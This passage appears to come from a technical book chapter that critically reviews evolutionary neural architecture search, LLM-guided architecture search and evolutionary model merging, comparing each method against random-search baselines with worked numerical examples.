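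The population held 1,000 networks, and 250 computers worked on it at once. Each computer picked two networks at random, deleted the one that was less accurate on 5,000 held-back images, and copied the other. It then mutated the copy once, trained it and added it to the population. A mutation could insert, remove or resize a convolution, add or remove a link that skips layers, change the learning rate, reset the weights, or train the network for longer.

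Every starting network had a single layer, no convolutions and very poor accuracy. The researchers chose this start to avoid "rigging" the experiment. Runs typically ended with a network that was 94.1% accurate on the test images, and the best reached 94.6%. ResNet, a well-known design from 2016, scored 93.4%. Wide ResNet, also from 2016, scored 96.0%. The available mutations could have built Wide ResNet, but the search did not find it.

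People still influenced the search, even though it started from poor networks. The researchers chose mutations that resembled changes a human designer might try, and a single mutation could insert a complete convolution. The search therefore determined where convolutions went and how large they were, but the researchers supplied the operation itself. The search also relied mostly on mutation, so the main results provide little evidence about recombination.

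### Removing the oldest network

*Regularized Evolution for Image Classifier Architecture Search* (Real, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2018) left much less open to search than the previous study. It used a search space that other researchers had built for a reinforcement-learning method. Every network in that space is a stack of small modules called cells. There are two types of cell, one of which shrinks the image, and all cells of a type are identical.

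A cell takes five steps. In each step it picks two earlier results, applies one of eight operations to each, and adds the outputs. Across the two cell types, the search makes 40 choices, 20 of inputs and 20 of operations. These choices allow about 3 × 10^29 descriptions, although many describe the same network. People fixed everything else, including how the cells connect and how many there are.

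The algorithm kept 100 networks. In each cycle it drew 25 at random, copied the most accurate of them, changed one input or operation in the copy, and trained it. Then it removed the oldest network in the population, however accurate it was.

This rule limits the effect of luck. Training is partly random, so a mediocre architecture sometimes gets a high score. If a search removes only poor scorers, a lucky network can stay in the population indefinitely and keep producing children. The rule removes every network after 100 cycles. A network that stayed the best throughout that time would appear in about 22% of the draws and so have about 22 children. Its architecture lasts only if those children also score well after their training.

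Real and his co-authors compared evolution with random search and with the original reinforcement-learning method, in which a second network proposes architectures and learns from their scores. They ran each method five times, with 20,000 small networks per run and the same training code for all three methods. One run used 450 graphics processors for about a week. Evolution improved fastest at first. By the end, evolution and reinforcement learning had reached similar accuracy, and both did better than random search. The evolved networks also needed less computation than those from reinforcement learning.

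This was a proper random-search baseline, but the study is less informative about selection. Real and colleagues point out that drawing one network per cycle instead of 25 would turn their method into a kind of random search, because the parent's score would no longer matter. But the smallest draw among the five settings they tried was two.

The best evolved architecture, AmoebaNet-A, later set a record on ImageNet, a set of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes. The researchers first enlarged the network by hand until they ran out of memory. It then classified 83.9% of the images correctly.

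### How close random search came

Random search lost that comparison, but it did much better in others. In *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, Li and Talwalkar (2019) tested it on CIFAR-10 and a standard set of English text. A random search that stopped training weak candidates early did at least as well as ENAS, a leading search method. A version that let candidates share weights did better still and was competitive with the best published results.

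They also checked whether anyone could repeat the published searches. None of the recent conference papers they examined supplied everything needed to reproduce its result exactly, because even those released with code left out the random seeds. All but two reported only the best architecture found, presumably from a single run. Leaving out less successful runs can make a search look better than it is.

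Yang and colleagues, in *NAS evaluation is frustratingly hard* (2019), asked how good an average network from the same space would be. They measured each search by

relative improvement = 100 × (accuracy of the searched network − average accuracy of random networks) / average accuracy of random networks

In a comparison of eight search methods on five datasets, many barely beat the average of random networks. For example, if the searched network is 97.5% accurate and random ones average 97.0%, the improvement is about 0.5%.

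Matching the average random network is easier than matching a random-search baseline, which keeps the best network it draws. If accuracies in a space follow a bell curve around 97.0% with a standard deviation of 0.2 points, the best of 100 random networks will typically reach about 97.5%. A search that only matched the average would fall half a point short of that baseline.

Random networks do well in these spaces because people have already excluded most of the bad ones. In the space that Yang and colleagues studied most closely, the search chose the operations inside each cell, while people decided how to stack the cells and how to train the network. The stacking and training mattered more than the operations. If a study compares a network found by search in a good space with an older network trained in an older way, the gains from better stacking and training will also look like results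 of the search.

Searches sometimes clearly beat random sampling. *NAS-FAS* (2020) describes a search for networks that detect face spoofing, such as holding a mask up to a face-recognition camera. The networks it found beat random ones in all four search spaces tested. But the search used gradient descent instead of a population, and the choice of space again made a large difference.

### One network that holds every candidate

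Training thousands of networks separately takes a lot of computation. *Weight sharing* avoids this by placing all the candidates inside one large network. If a network has ten positions and each can hold any of eight operations, there are 8^10, or about 1.07 billion, possible networks. The large network needs only 80 sets of weights, one for each operation at each position.

In a simple version, each step of training the large network picks one candidate at random and adjusts only its ten sets of weights. Each set also belongs to about 134 million other candidates, and 74% of all candidates use at least one of the ten. After training, the search can score any candidate by switching on its ten operations and measuring the accuracy, without training it separately. It then trains only the highest-scoring candidate from scratch.

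This resembles implicit parallelism, Holland's claim that scoring one string also tests the many schemata it contains. An operation fixed at one position is a schema of order 1, and each training step affects every candidate that contains it. But unlike scoring a string, a training step changes weights that other candidates depend on, and may make them worse. As with Holland's N³ estimate, the number of candidates also overstates the amount of information, because a billion scores that all come from 80 sets of weights are far from independent.

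Sharing weights can also bias the choice of operation, because each operation's weights have to work with whatever operations might fill the other nine positions. This may favour operations that combine well with many others, like the mixable genes Livnat and colleagues described, over an operation that would excel in one particular network with its own weights.

The method is useful only if shared weights rank the candidates in roughly the order they would have after separate training. Researchers often measure this with Kendall's tau, which is the number of pairs that both methods rank in the same order, minus the number they rank in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. Four networks make six pairs. If shared weights order four pairs correctly and two incorrectly, tau is (4 − 2)/6, or 0.33. Perfect agreement gives 1, and a random ranking averages 0.

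Studies disagree on how well weight sharing ranks architectures. In 2019, Kaicheng Yu and colleagues found that it degraded the ranking so badly that the ranking did not reflect the networks' true performance. The search methods they tested did about as well, on average, as picking architectures at random. In 2020, Aloïs Pourchot and colleagues compared weight-sharing rankings with a large published table of separately trained networks and found reasonable agreement, but weight sharing seldom gave a significant advantage over random search. A method that scores a billion candidates with little compute may still choose no better than random search if the scores are too inaccurate or the candidates too similar.

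### Learning algorithms built from basic operations

If random search does well because people have filled the space with good networks, evolution should have a larger advantage in a space where good solutions are rare. *AutoML-Zero* (Real, Liang and colleagues, 2020) built such a space by removing layers, convolutions and gradient descent, leaving only basic mathematical operations such as addition and multiplication.

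Each variant is a program with three functions. One sets up the memory, one makes a prediction, and one updates the memory after the program receives the right answer. The memory holds single numbers, lists of numbers and grids of numbers. A typical instruction from *Unified Functional Hashing in Automatic Machine Learning* (2023), which reuses the setup, adds the numbers at addresses 0 and 5 and writes the result to address 2. All three functions start empty. A program's fitness is its accuracy on held-back examples after training on a small set of labelled ones.

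A simple linear learner needs about five such instructions. One combines the input with a list of weights to make a prediction. The other four subtract the prediction from the right answer, scale the error by the learning rate, multiply the input by the scaled error, and add the result to the weights. If there are ten operations and each instruction uses three addresses, with four choices for each, there are 640 possible instructions. Five chosen at random will match this exact program about once in 10^14 attempts. Many other programs would work equally well, so the odds of finding a working one are better, but they fall quickly as programs get longer.

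Evolution's advantage over random search grew as the tasks got harder. This is much stronger evidence for population-based search than the image-classifier results, because the search space was not full of good answers.

The search then found two-layer neural networks that learn by backpropagation, the standard way to calculate how each weight contributes to the error. When Real and colleagues ran the search directly on variants of CIFAR-10, it found better programs. Some multiplied two transformed versions of the input together, some kept every training step the same size, and some averaged their weights over the course of training. When training data was scarce, programs evolved something like *dropout*, which injects randomness to stop a network from memorising its examples.

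People had already invented all of these techniques, but nobody had put them into the starting programs. Those programs were empty and could not learn anything, so the ability to learn from examples was new. It was also what the search was aimed at, since the fitness function rewarded it and the researchers had set out to see whether evolution could reach known algorithms.

They had also narrowed the search more than "from scratch" suggests. The three functions are built for a learner that takes in an example, makes a prediction and corrects itself. Lists and grids of numbers suit neural network calculations, and one available instruction fills memory with random numbers from a bell curve, a common way to initialise such networks. The small memory left little room for a learner that stores all its examples and compares new cases with them. The setup therefore made a neural network easier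 to build than many alternatives, although it did not include one.

### Genesys and the search for language-model architectures

Most random changes to a complicated program break it. A language model can propose changes that are more likely to work, but its proposals also draw on published research, so an idea that seems to come from the search may already have been in the model's training data.

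*Language Modeling by Language Models* (Cheng, Clark and Richardson, 2025) uses this approach in Genesys, a system that searches for new language-model architectures. Genesys starts from five human designs: the transformer used in GPT models and four alternatives, Mamba2, RetNet, RWKV6 and TTT. It represents each design as a tree of code units. A language model rewrites part of one design in 75% of proposals, combines units from two designs in 20%, and starts afresh in 5%. The model can consult a library of 297 research papers. A second model reviews each proposal, and others turn the accepted ones into code.

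Producing working code was a major obstacle, because a design has to run, train stably, and not look ahead at the words it is supposed to predict. Genesys writes and checks one unit at a time and keeps each unit that passes. This has the same advantage as saving completed blocks in the idealised genetic algorithm for the Royal Road. In a test on 100 proposals, the full system produced valid code for 92%, compared with about 6% when a model wrote the whole design at once.

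To save computation, Genesys tests most designs only at a small size. Its budget allowed for about 1,000 networks with 14 million weights but only five with 350 million. A design's fitness is its average accuracy across a set of language tasks and the sizes tested.

Cheng and colleagues ran several versions of the search for 300 designs each, and tracked the average fitness of the population.

| Version of Genesys | Rise in average fitness by the end | Highest rise during the run |
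|---|---|---|
| Full system | 4.10% | 4.16% |
| No access to research papers | 3.37% | 3.67% |
| Parents chosen without regard to scores | 2.20% | 2.33% |
| Only the five starting designs as parents, but later designs available as reading | 2.81% | 4.61% |
| Only the five starting designs as parents, with no access to later designs | 0.01% | 0.69% |

The third version, the control without selection by score, initially gained about half as much as the full system. After 500 designs, the gap had widened to 1.69% against 5.87%. Selection by score clearly helped, but the average still rose without it, so some of the improvement came from the proposals themselves.

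The last version is close to a random-search baseline, since the language model keeps proposing changes to the same five designs and improvements don't accumulate. Its population average hardly moved, though one design could still have been excellent. None of these versions kept mutation but dropped crossover, so we don't know whether combining designs helped.

The discovered designs were about as good as the human ones. Cheng and colleagues trained the best five at 350 million weights and tested them on nine tasks. The strongest, a variant of the transformer, averaged 61.81%, compared with 61.78% for the GPT design and 49.49% for random guessing. The discovered designs had the top score on six of the nine tasks, but those top scores were spread across all five designs. On average, the five discovered designs scored 60.17% and the five human ones 60.77%.

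### Sharing evidence between searches

Scoring uses the most compute in this kind of search, and training even a small language model on all its data leaves room for only a few attempts. *Discovered, Not Designed* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) describes Population Evolution, a method that researchers at Meta used to try to get around this limit.

The method runs five searches in parallel, each on a different dataset or a different slice of one. In each search, a language model edits the code that defines or trains a network. When an edit raises the score enough, the system adds it to a shared ledger, makes the same edit to the starting code of the other four searches, and retrains there. The ledger also records failures. Before each new proposal, the language model receives a summary of which edits worked in which searches. Each search keeps its own collection of programs, but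 the model can adapt or combine ideas from the others.

For language models, the researchers started from a network with 185 million weights and a training set of about 97 billion tokens. Each of the five searches used only 2% or 5% of that text. To reach full training, an edit had to pass a series of tests, all measured relative to the unmodified network's accuracy on the same data:

- It had to raise accuracy by at least 2% in its own search.
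- It had to raise accuracy by at least 1% in at least two of the other four.
- It had to raise accuracy by at least 2% on both of two larger slices, each about 10% of the text.

The researchers then trained the network on all the text and counted the edit as a success if accuracy rose by at least 1%. They hid these final results from the language model, so that a few early successes would not push all five searches towards similar designs.

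The experiment compared Population Evolution with five ordinary searches that trained every candidate on the full text. With the same total computation, Population Evolution could test 100 proposals per search on small slices of the text, while each ordinary search could test only 14 on the full text. Population Evolution's best edit raised accuracy by 2.48%, compared with 0.92% for the ordinary searches. Population Evolution produced 13 successes in 39 full trainings, while the ordinary searches had none in 70.

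The 2.48% gain is relative. Average accuracy on seven language tests rose by one percentage point, from 40.25% to 41.25%. The count of 13 against none also depends on the threshold the researchers chose, and at 0.5% it would have been 21 against 6. They ran each method once and measured the unmodified network's full training only once, so nobody knows how much these numbers would change if the experiment were repeated.

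It is also unclear whether sharing evidence was responsible. The two methods also differed in their use of small training slices and screening, and the small slices alone gave Population Evolution seven times as many proposals. A fairer test of sharing would keep the small slices and the screening but remove the shared ledger.

The same paper has a closer test of this kind on recommendation systems, where searches that shared evidence and searches that worked alone made the same number of proposals on the same datasets. Their best gains on five ranking datasets averaged 8.97% with sharing and 7.01% without. But without one of the five datasets, the searches that worked alone were ahead by about 1.1 percentage points.

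The edits were mostly familiar. The 13 successful ones changed the optimiser or how the network encodes the positions of words, or averaged several copies of the weights saved late in training. The best edit averaged weights over roughly the final 20% of training, and Peng and colleagues describe it as an adaptation of established techniques. AutoML-Zero had also rediscovered weight averaging six years earlier, without using a language model whose training data could have included it.

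They also traced how this edit came about. A search on another slice had already found that averaging helped, and that evidence was in the ledger before this search first tried averaging. Thirty proposals later, this search arrived at the 20% window by editing a version that had already reached 41.13%, so the last step added only 0.12 points. This fits the idea that useful parts spread between searches and improve in small steps, though the language model might have thought of averaging without the ledger.

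The results were weaker when the system searched for better reinforcement-learning algorithms, where the language model could change how training rewards a network for writing correct programs. The largest gain in the small-scale searches was 32.35%, but that was an increase from about 11 problems solved to 15, out of 408. The best search without sharing solved 14.

At a larger scale, the best design raised the score by 6.64% on 423 problems that the researchers also used to select it. On 632 problems that they did not use for selection, their best Population Evolution design solved 146 (23.10%) and the unmodified algorithm solved 147 (23.26%), a difference well within the variation between training runs.

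### Learning rules with the standard methods forbidden

A language model's training data includes the standard methods, so one way to get something different is to forbid them. Sygkounas, Loutfi and Persson (2026), in *Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models*, did this for *update rules*, the code that turns an agent's experience into changes to its network. They banned the mechanisms central to most existing algorithms, including any that learn from their own estimates of future reward.

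A language model mutated a rule by rewriting one whole component, or crossed two rules by combining their code. To score a rule, the system trained agents with it five times on each of five control tasks, such as balancing a pole or making a simulated animal run. The researchers fixed the agents' network and optimiser, so that differences in score would come from the rule. One generation took about 30 hours on four graphics processors, and a run lasted ten generations.

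When crossing two rules, the system chose the second parent partly for its score and partly for how much its code differed from the first. Choosing parents by score alone tends to pair a rule with a near-copy of itself, and crossing the two changes almost nothing. The best fitness reached 0.65 to 0.69 on a scale from 0 to 1 with both criteria, compared with about 0.50 or 0.56 with only one. This suggests that recombination works better between good parents that differ, but each figure comes from very few runs.

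The two best rules learn a model of the environment and use it to plan a few steps ahead. One then trains the agent to copy those plans. On a swimming task, this rule averaged 248, while two widely used algorithms, PPO and SAC, averaged 95 and 88. On a walking task, it scored 1,604, compared with 3,163 for PPO and 4,595 for SAC.

The search did not use swimming as a task, so the swimming result reflects more than fitting the fitness function. But after the search, the researchers tuned the evolved rules' internal settings separately for each task, and they reported the best agent from each training run. In many runs, the score reached a high level and then dropped.

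Sygkounas and colleagues say that their rules are novel recombinations of existing mechanisms, not fundamentally new kinds of update. They attribute this to the structure of the search space and the limits of the language model. Short-range planning with a learned model is a well-known approach, and banning the most common methods seems to have led the search to other published methods.

### Better scores and new abilities

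A change of architecture or learning rule can in principle create a new capability. For example, a linear classifier cannot learn to tell whether two binary inputs differ for all four possible input pairs, however many times it is trained, but a two-layer network can. The AutoML-Zero search overcame a limit of this kind when it moved from linear programs to two-layer networks. People had overcome the same limit decades before, and the fitness function rewarded the result, but no starting program had the ability.

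The other searches in this section improved scores on tasks that existing networks could already do to some extent. The evolved image classifier scored 1.2 points higher than ResNet in test accuracy, a net gain of about 120 images in 10,000. ResNet was not necessarily incapable of classifying those images, because training is partly random. Two networks with the same architecture often classify hard images differently, and ResNet might get many of the 120 right after another training run.

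To test for a new capability, researchers would have to train the original design many times and look for problems that it never solved but that the new design solved reliably. Each training run would count as one attempt, as each sampled answer does in pass@k. Extra attempts could matter a lot, judging by the 2017 classifiers. When Real and colleagues let the best two networks from each population vote, accuracy rose from 94.6% to 95.6%, almost as much as the gain over ResNet, without any new architecture. For a language model, each attempt would be a complete training run, and Peng and colleagues had the budget for only one run of their unmodified network.

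## Search over merges of trained models

Architecture searches use most of their computation for training. *Model merging* skips that step by combining the weights or layers of already-trained models. Building and scoring a merged variant takes minutes, so a search can try a thousand variants. Merging also makes it easier to check whether a capability is new, since researchers can test each parent model on its own.

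### Adding up task vectors

Most merges use models with a common ancestor. One team trains a general base model, and other people *fine-tune* copies of it, which means training them further on something narrower. Subtracting the base model's weights from a fine-tuned model's weights gives a *task vector*, the list of changes that fine-tuning made. A merge multiplies each task vector by some number and adds the results to the base:

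merged weights = base weights + λ1 × (task vector 1) + λ2 × (task vector 2) + …

Suppose a base model has two weights, 1.0 and 2.0. Fine-tuning on mathematics moves them to 1.4 and 1.9, and fine-tuning on Japanese moves them to 0.9 and 2.6. The task vectors are (0.4, −0.1) and (−0.1, 0.6). If both multipliers are 0.5, the merged weights are 1.15 and 2.25, the plain average of the two fine-tuned models. If both are 1, the merged weights are 1.3 and 2.5, which keeps more of each parent's largest change.

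The two parents changed both weights in opposite directions, so the changes partly cancel. A method called TIES drops the smallest changes, picks one direction for each weight, and averages only the changes in that direction. Another, DARE, deletes a random share of the changes in each task vector and enlarges the rest to compensate. If it deletes three quarters of the changes, it multiplies the others by four. The share of changes that a recipe keeps is its *density*. People used to choose multipliers and densities by trial and error, but a search can also choose them.

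### Routing text through the layers of two models

A merge can also keep the weights unchanged and alter the order in which text passes through the layers. In *Evolutionary Optimization of Model Merging Recipes*, Akiba, Shing and colleagues (2024) at Sakana AI in Tokyo searched over both kinds of merge. Their layer search takes two models with 32 layers each and places three copies of the combined 64 layers in a row. It either includes or skips the layer in each of the 192 slots, which allows 2^192 routes, or about 6 × 10^57.

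Training fits each layer to the output of the layer before it, so a jump between models can produce nonsense. The search therefore also sets a number that scales the input at each jump. The best route went through nearly every layer of the first model and then alternated between layers from both. Removing the scaling from this evolved model reduced its performance by more than 20 percent.

In a search with larger models, the evolved route skipped layer 30 of an English mathematics model. Removing only that layer from the original model raised its score on 250 Japanese mathematics problems from 8% to 10%, or by about five problems. A little of the improvement therefore came from deleting a harmful layer, which does not require merging with a second model.

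### A Japanese model that could do mathematics

The main experiment merged one Japanese model with two English mathematics models, all fine-tuned from the same base. The fitness function was accuracy on 1,069 word problems translated into Japanese, and the final test used 250 others. An answer counted as correct only if the final number was right and the reasoning was in Japanese.

| Model | Japanese mathematics problems solved |
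|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, the common base | 2.0% |
| Shisa Gamma 7B, the Japanese parent | 9.6% |
| WizardMath 7B, a mathematics parent | 18.4% |
| Abel 7B, a mathematics parent | 30.0% |
| Child merged in weights from all three parents | 52.0% |
| Child that routes text through layers of Abel and Shisa Gamma | 36.4% |
| Child that routes text through layers of the weight-merged child and Shisa Gamma | 55.2% |
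| DARE with TIES, using settings from a tutorial | 35.2% |
| Best parent after fine-tuning on the 1,069 problems | 43.2% |

The search used CMA-ES, an evolutionary method that samples recipes around a current best guess, then adjusts the guess and the spread of the samples to favour the recipes that scored well. The weight merge had only six settings, a multiplier and a density for each of the three parents. Giving groups of layers their own settings did not notably improve the results.

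After 1,000 trials, the best recipe's three multipliers were similar and added up to nearly 2. In a plain average they would add up to 1, so the recipe amplified the parents' changes. It also gave the highest density to the Japanese model, which had been trained much longer than the others and so probably had more changes worth keeping.

### One new ability or two old ones

The team expected the child to solve mathematics problems in Japanese because they chose its parents for that purpose. The choice of parents mattered, since adding eight unrelated models, such as a German one and a biomedical one, lowered the child's score from 50.0% to 40.8% in a slightly different version of the search.

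It is harder to say whether the ability was new. Akiba and colleagues compared the answers problem by problem and found that the child solved some that all three parents had failed. The total scores could not show this, because the parents' scores add up to 58%, so they could together have covered everything the child solved if they had solved entirely different problems. But each parent had only one attempt at each problem, with no randomness in its choice of words, and nobody sampled the parents repeatedly to see whether they could sometimes solve the problems they failed.

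The parents failed largely because of language. WizardMath solves 83.2% of the problems in the English test from which the Japanese ones come. When the researchers examined a layer-routed child, they found that it improved on its mathematics parent in two main ways. On some problems, the parent had reasoned correctly but in English, which the scoring rule counted as wrong. On others, the parent had reasoned in Japanese but misunderstood the problem or made a mistake. Switching to Japanese is a much smaller gain than understanding a problem the parent could not.

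A stricter test would have the Japanese model translate each problem for WizardMath and then translate the solution back. If the two models together did as well as the merged model, the merge would only have put two existing abilities into one model. Akiba and colleagues give a reason to expect the pair to do worse on some questions, which is that a problem may depend on knowledge of Japanese culture that an English model lacks even after translation. Their merged models answered some questions of this kind, but the claim that translation would fail is an untested prediction.

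Merging a text model into a model that also sees images gives a clearer test, because the text model cannot do the combined task at all. In *Investigating Cross-Modal Skill Injection*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried nine merging methods this way, tuning some with a grid of settings instead of an evolutionary search. The merged models gained an average of 28.1 points on following instructions about images and 3.4 points on questions in Chinese and Japanese. They gained only about 1 point on the mathematics questions in one visual test, and on another, more than half of the merges made the model worse.

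Xu and colleagues suggest that following instructions works much the same way with or without an image, while visual mathematics needs perception and reasoning at once. Merged models often improved at geometry but got worse at reading charts. Like the mixable genes described earlier, a skill survives merging more easily if it works in many combinations.

### Evolved recipes and simple ones

Sakana's evolved recipe beat the tutorial settings by 16.8 points, so tuning helped. The paper's comparisons include default settings and fine-tuning but not random search, so they don't show that evolution was needed to tune six numbers.

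Computing time is one reason to leave it out. Akizuki, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Surrogate Benchmarks for Model Merging Optimization*, report that scoring one recipe took about five minutes on a data-centre graphics processor, so 1,000 random recipes would take about 83 hours. They trained a model to predict a merge's score from its recipe, using about 133,000 scored recipes for two of Sakana's parents. The predictions were accurate enough to compare search methods, and a comparison took only minutes on a laptop. In one comparison, a variant of CMA-ES beat another evolutionary method on the problems used for selection, but the difference on the test problems was small.

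Simple recipes can also do well. *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* (2025) merged fine-tuned models from four families, with twelve models per base, and tested them on sixteen benchmarks. Task arithmetic, the weighted sum described above, reliably produced a merge that beat the base and every parent, but TIES and the other, more elaborate methods did not. So a merged model that outscores all its parents is not, by itself, evidence that evolution found something a simple recipe would miss.

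*EvoGM* (Jiang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compares evolved and fixed recipes for merging ten small models fine-tuned on different material. Its own method trains a small network to turn poor recipes into good ones. The published averages mix test scores with scores on the problems used for selection, which favours the search methods. On the test problems alone, how evolved recipes compare with fixed ones depends on how many tasks one merge has to serve.

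| Method | One merge for all eight tasks | A separate merge for each task |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed task arithmetic | 34.7% | 34.7% |
| CMA-ES | 34.9% | 38.4% |
| EvoGM | 35.5% | 41.9% |

A plain average scored 32.9%, and the best single parent for each task averaged 37.3%. When one merge had to cover all eight tasks, evolution gained less than a point over the fixed recipe, and choosing the right parent for each task worked better than any merge. When merges could specialise, evolution found ones that beat the best parent on average. Much of the gain came from problems about graphs, where EvoGM's merge scored 53.7% and the best parent 37.6%. The search targeted that ability, and the best parent already had much of it, so the average cannot show whether the merge solved problems that no parent could.

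### Keeping different models and choosing their mates

CMA-ES returns a single merge recipe. Other methods keep an archive of merged models and cross them again, so a new model can inherit combinations from several earlier merges.

*Agent Skill Acquisition for Large Language Models via CycleQD* (2024) uses merging as the crossover step in quality-diversity search, which keeps good variants that behave differently from one another. It starts from models that each specialise in one task. Suppose the tasks are coding, database queries and file management. In one generation, CycleQD keeps the best coder for each combination of database and file-management skill levels. In the next, it keeps the best database model for each combination of the other two skill levels, and so on. This rotation prevents one task from dominating the search. CycleQD also mutates the merged models along the main directions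 of their weight matrices, which can produce models that mixing the parents could not.

A later system, M2N2, avoids choosing a grid of skills in advance. Abrantes, Lange and Tang (2025), in *Competition and Attraction Improve Model Fusion*, describe its three parts:

- **Split points.** M2N2 picks a random place in the list of weights and a random mixing ratio. Before the split, the child takes, say, 70% from parent A and 30% from parent B, and after it the proportions are reversed. Repeated merges build up many boundaries, so nobody has to decide which weights belong together.
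- **Competition.** Each test problem has a limited amount of fitness to give, usually 1 point for problems that a model either solves or fails. If ten models solve a problem, each gets 0.1. If only one solves it, that model gets the whole point. A mediocre model with a rare skill can therefore survive.
- **Choice of mates.** M2N2 chooses one parent by fitness and then favours a partner that does well where the first parent does badly, with extra credit for problems that few models solve.

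Suppose M2N2 is choosing a mate for model A, which solves only problem 1. Model B solves problems 1 and 2, and model C solves only problem 3. If four models in the archive solve problem 2 and only C solves problem 3, the attraction score is 1/4 for B and 1 for C. M2N2 is therefore more likely to pair A with C, even though B solves more problems.

The researchers first used M2N2 to evolve small networks that recognise handwritten digits, starting from random weights. M2N2 reached higher accuracy than the other merging methods and about the same accuracy as CMA-ES, which took around 15 times as long. The final networks had a new capability, but the search was explicitly aimed at it. Merging was not solely responsible, because mutation added weights that no starting network had.

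These runs also show how recombination can hurt. With crossover, an ordinary genetic algorithm improved faster at first but settled on a worse solution than it did without crossover, because the members of the population had become too similar, much as in the Royal Road experiments. M2N2's competition kept the population varied for longer, and reducing the competition made the search settle earlier on worse networks.

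M2N2 merged two language models, one for mathematics and one trained to shop on a simulated website. The mathematics model solved 74.2% of the mathematics problems and scored 0 at shopping, while the shopping model solved 6.3% and scored 88.9. The merged model solved 40.2% and scored 86.8. It could do both jobs, but it lost almost half of the mathematics model's ability in mathematics. Merging models with very different skills is a compromise, and the average of the two scores hides the size of this loss.

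Abrantes and colleagues say that both split points and the choice of mates were crucial. Their results support the claim about split points more strongly. Removing split points lowered the average from 63.5 to 61.2, while removing the choice of mates lowered it only to 63.0, a drop smaller than the variation between the three runs.

### An image model that kept its English

The same team merged four image generators, one trained on Japanese prompts and three trained mainly on English ones. The fitness function used only Japanese captions and rewarded images that resembled the matching photographs, but the merged model also responded well to English prompts.

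To measure this, the researchers gave each model 100 captions in both languages and compared the two images it generated for each caption. The child's average similarity was 0.79, compared with 0.70 for the Japanese parent and less than 0.59 for the others. The score measures consistency between languages, so a model could score well by misreading both captions the same way. But the sample images also fit the English prompts.

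The search did not target English understanding, since no English caption affected any score, but the ability was not new because three parents already had it. Handling both languages well in one model is a better candidate for a new capability, since each parent was noticeably better in one of them. However, the researchers kept the Japanese parent's text-processing parts and merged only the parts that draw the image, so it would help to know how well that parent responds to English under several phrasings.

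The English ability probably survived as a side effect of selection for image quality. Weights from the English-trained models improved the images, which the fitness function rewarded, and keeping those weights also kept whatever they contributed to English. Abrantes and colleagues contrast this with fine-tuning on Japanese captions, which can overwrite abilities that the new training does not use.

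### Unwanted traits

Harmful traits can survive for the same reason. *AlignMerge* (2025) describes earlier research in which a single parent with poor safety behaviour dominated the merged model. The merged model produced more toxic text and was easier to trick into breaking its rules, but its scores on ordinary tasks barely changed. A search that selected only on those scores could have kept it.

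The effect depends on the parent models and the trait. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) merged instruction-tuned models with their base models in various proportions. As the base model's share grew, safety scores on a test of toxic text fell towards the base model's level. Scores on a test of hazardous knowledge stayed nearly flat, between 60% and 62% for one model. The paper argues that such a merge is always at least as safe as the base model, which anyone can already download. Two tests can't establish that, and the argument doesn't cover merges of several specialist models.

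*Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) also raises the possibility that a merged model could show unsafe behaviour that none of its parents had. This would be a new capability that nobody targeted, so showing it would take the same evidence as for a useful ability, including many attempts to draw the behaviour out of each parent. There is better evidence that merged models inherit their parents' flaws. Akiba and colleagues acknowledge that their models inherit the parents' limitations, including answers that lack logical coherence.

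### Evolving the models and their tests together

A fixed fitness function rewards only the abilities its designers thought to test. *Discovering Novel LLM Experts via Task-Capability Coevolution* (Dai, Meinardus and colleagues, 2026) lets the tests change along with the models. Its system, AC/DC, starts from at least three models fine-tuned from the same base model. It crosses models by mixing their task vectors, and mutates models by adding noise to the strengths of the main directions in their weight matrices.

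Meanwhile, a larger language model writes new tasks, each with an answer and a program to score it. It may write a harder version of a task that the current models usually solve, or an easier version of one they usually fail. AC/DC removes duplicates, tasks that no model can solve, and models that write gibberish. It then compares each model with the most similar models that perform better, and favours it if it solves different tasks from them. At the end, it picks a team of three or eight models that together solve the largest number of generated tasks.

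The researchers judge a team by its *coverage*, the fraction of questions that at least one member answers correctly:

coverage = (questions that at least one model answers correctly) / (all questions)

If one model solves questions 1 to 5 out of ten, another solves questions 4 to 7, and a third solves only question 8, the team's coverage is 80%, although its best member scores 50%. Coverage resembles pass@k, with k different models in place of k samples from one model, and is just as vulnerable to luck. Eight models guessing at random on four-option questions would have a coverage of about 90%.

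In the most informative comparison, one general model got as many attempts as the team had members. The table shows AC/DC's gain over that model in percentage points, first in coverage and then when a selection procedure chose one answer.

| Base model | Coverage, 3 models | Coverage, 8 models | One answer, 3 models | One answer, 8 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 7B | −0.45 | −1.04 | +2.33 | +0.34 |
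| Qwen2.5 7B | +0.40 | +0.61 | +0.27 | −0.83 |
| Qwen3 14B | +0.49 | +1.54 | +0.29 | +0.50 |
| DeepSeek V1 7B | +9.35 | +7.04 | +4.49 | +7.92 |
| Published average | +2.45 | +2.04 | +0.99 | +1.05 |

DeepSeek accounts for nearly all of the average gain in coverage. Without it, the average gain is 0.15 points with three models and 0.37 with eight. For Qwen2, asking the general model again was slightly better than using the evolved team. The four rows average 1.85 and 1.98 for a single answer, but the published averages are lower, so they may include results that the table leaves out.

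Choosing a single answer was hard, which cancelled much of the benefit of a varied team. Three-model AC/DC teams from all three Qwen families did worse than a team of three hand-picked specialists, but the DeepSeek team did 11.7 points better.

The changing tasks seemed to help. With eight models, coverage was 3.62 points higher than when the models evolved on a fixed set of generated tasks. AC/DC also reached 69.0% coverage, compared with 65.4% for CycleQD, even though CycleQD had selected models using benchmark-specific data. These comparisons show which search works better, but not whether its models have new abilities.

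Dai and colleagues show questions that an evolved model solved but all the comparison models failed, including a much larger model and a general model given eight attempts. They attribute one of these successes, on a physics question, to the evolved model's shorter answer. The test cut off answers at 1,024 tokens, and most of the other models reached that limit before finishing. AC/DC had selected for brevity by allowing only 512 tokens during the search. The starting models may already have had the physics knowledge needed for the answer. The researchers also say that AC/DC mainly finds skills by crossing models and that the abilities of the starting models limit what it can find.

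### Searching beyond the parents

One response to this limit is to search among weights that no mixture of the parents can produce. In the two-weight example, every weighted average of the parents lies on the straight line between (1.4, 1.9) and (0.9, 2.6). With three parents, the averages fill a triangle. Negative shares extend the line or triangle outwards, but real models have billions of weights, so nearly all possible changes still lie outside it.

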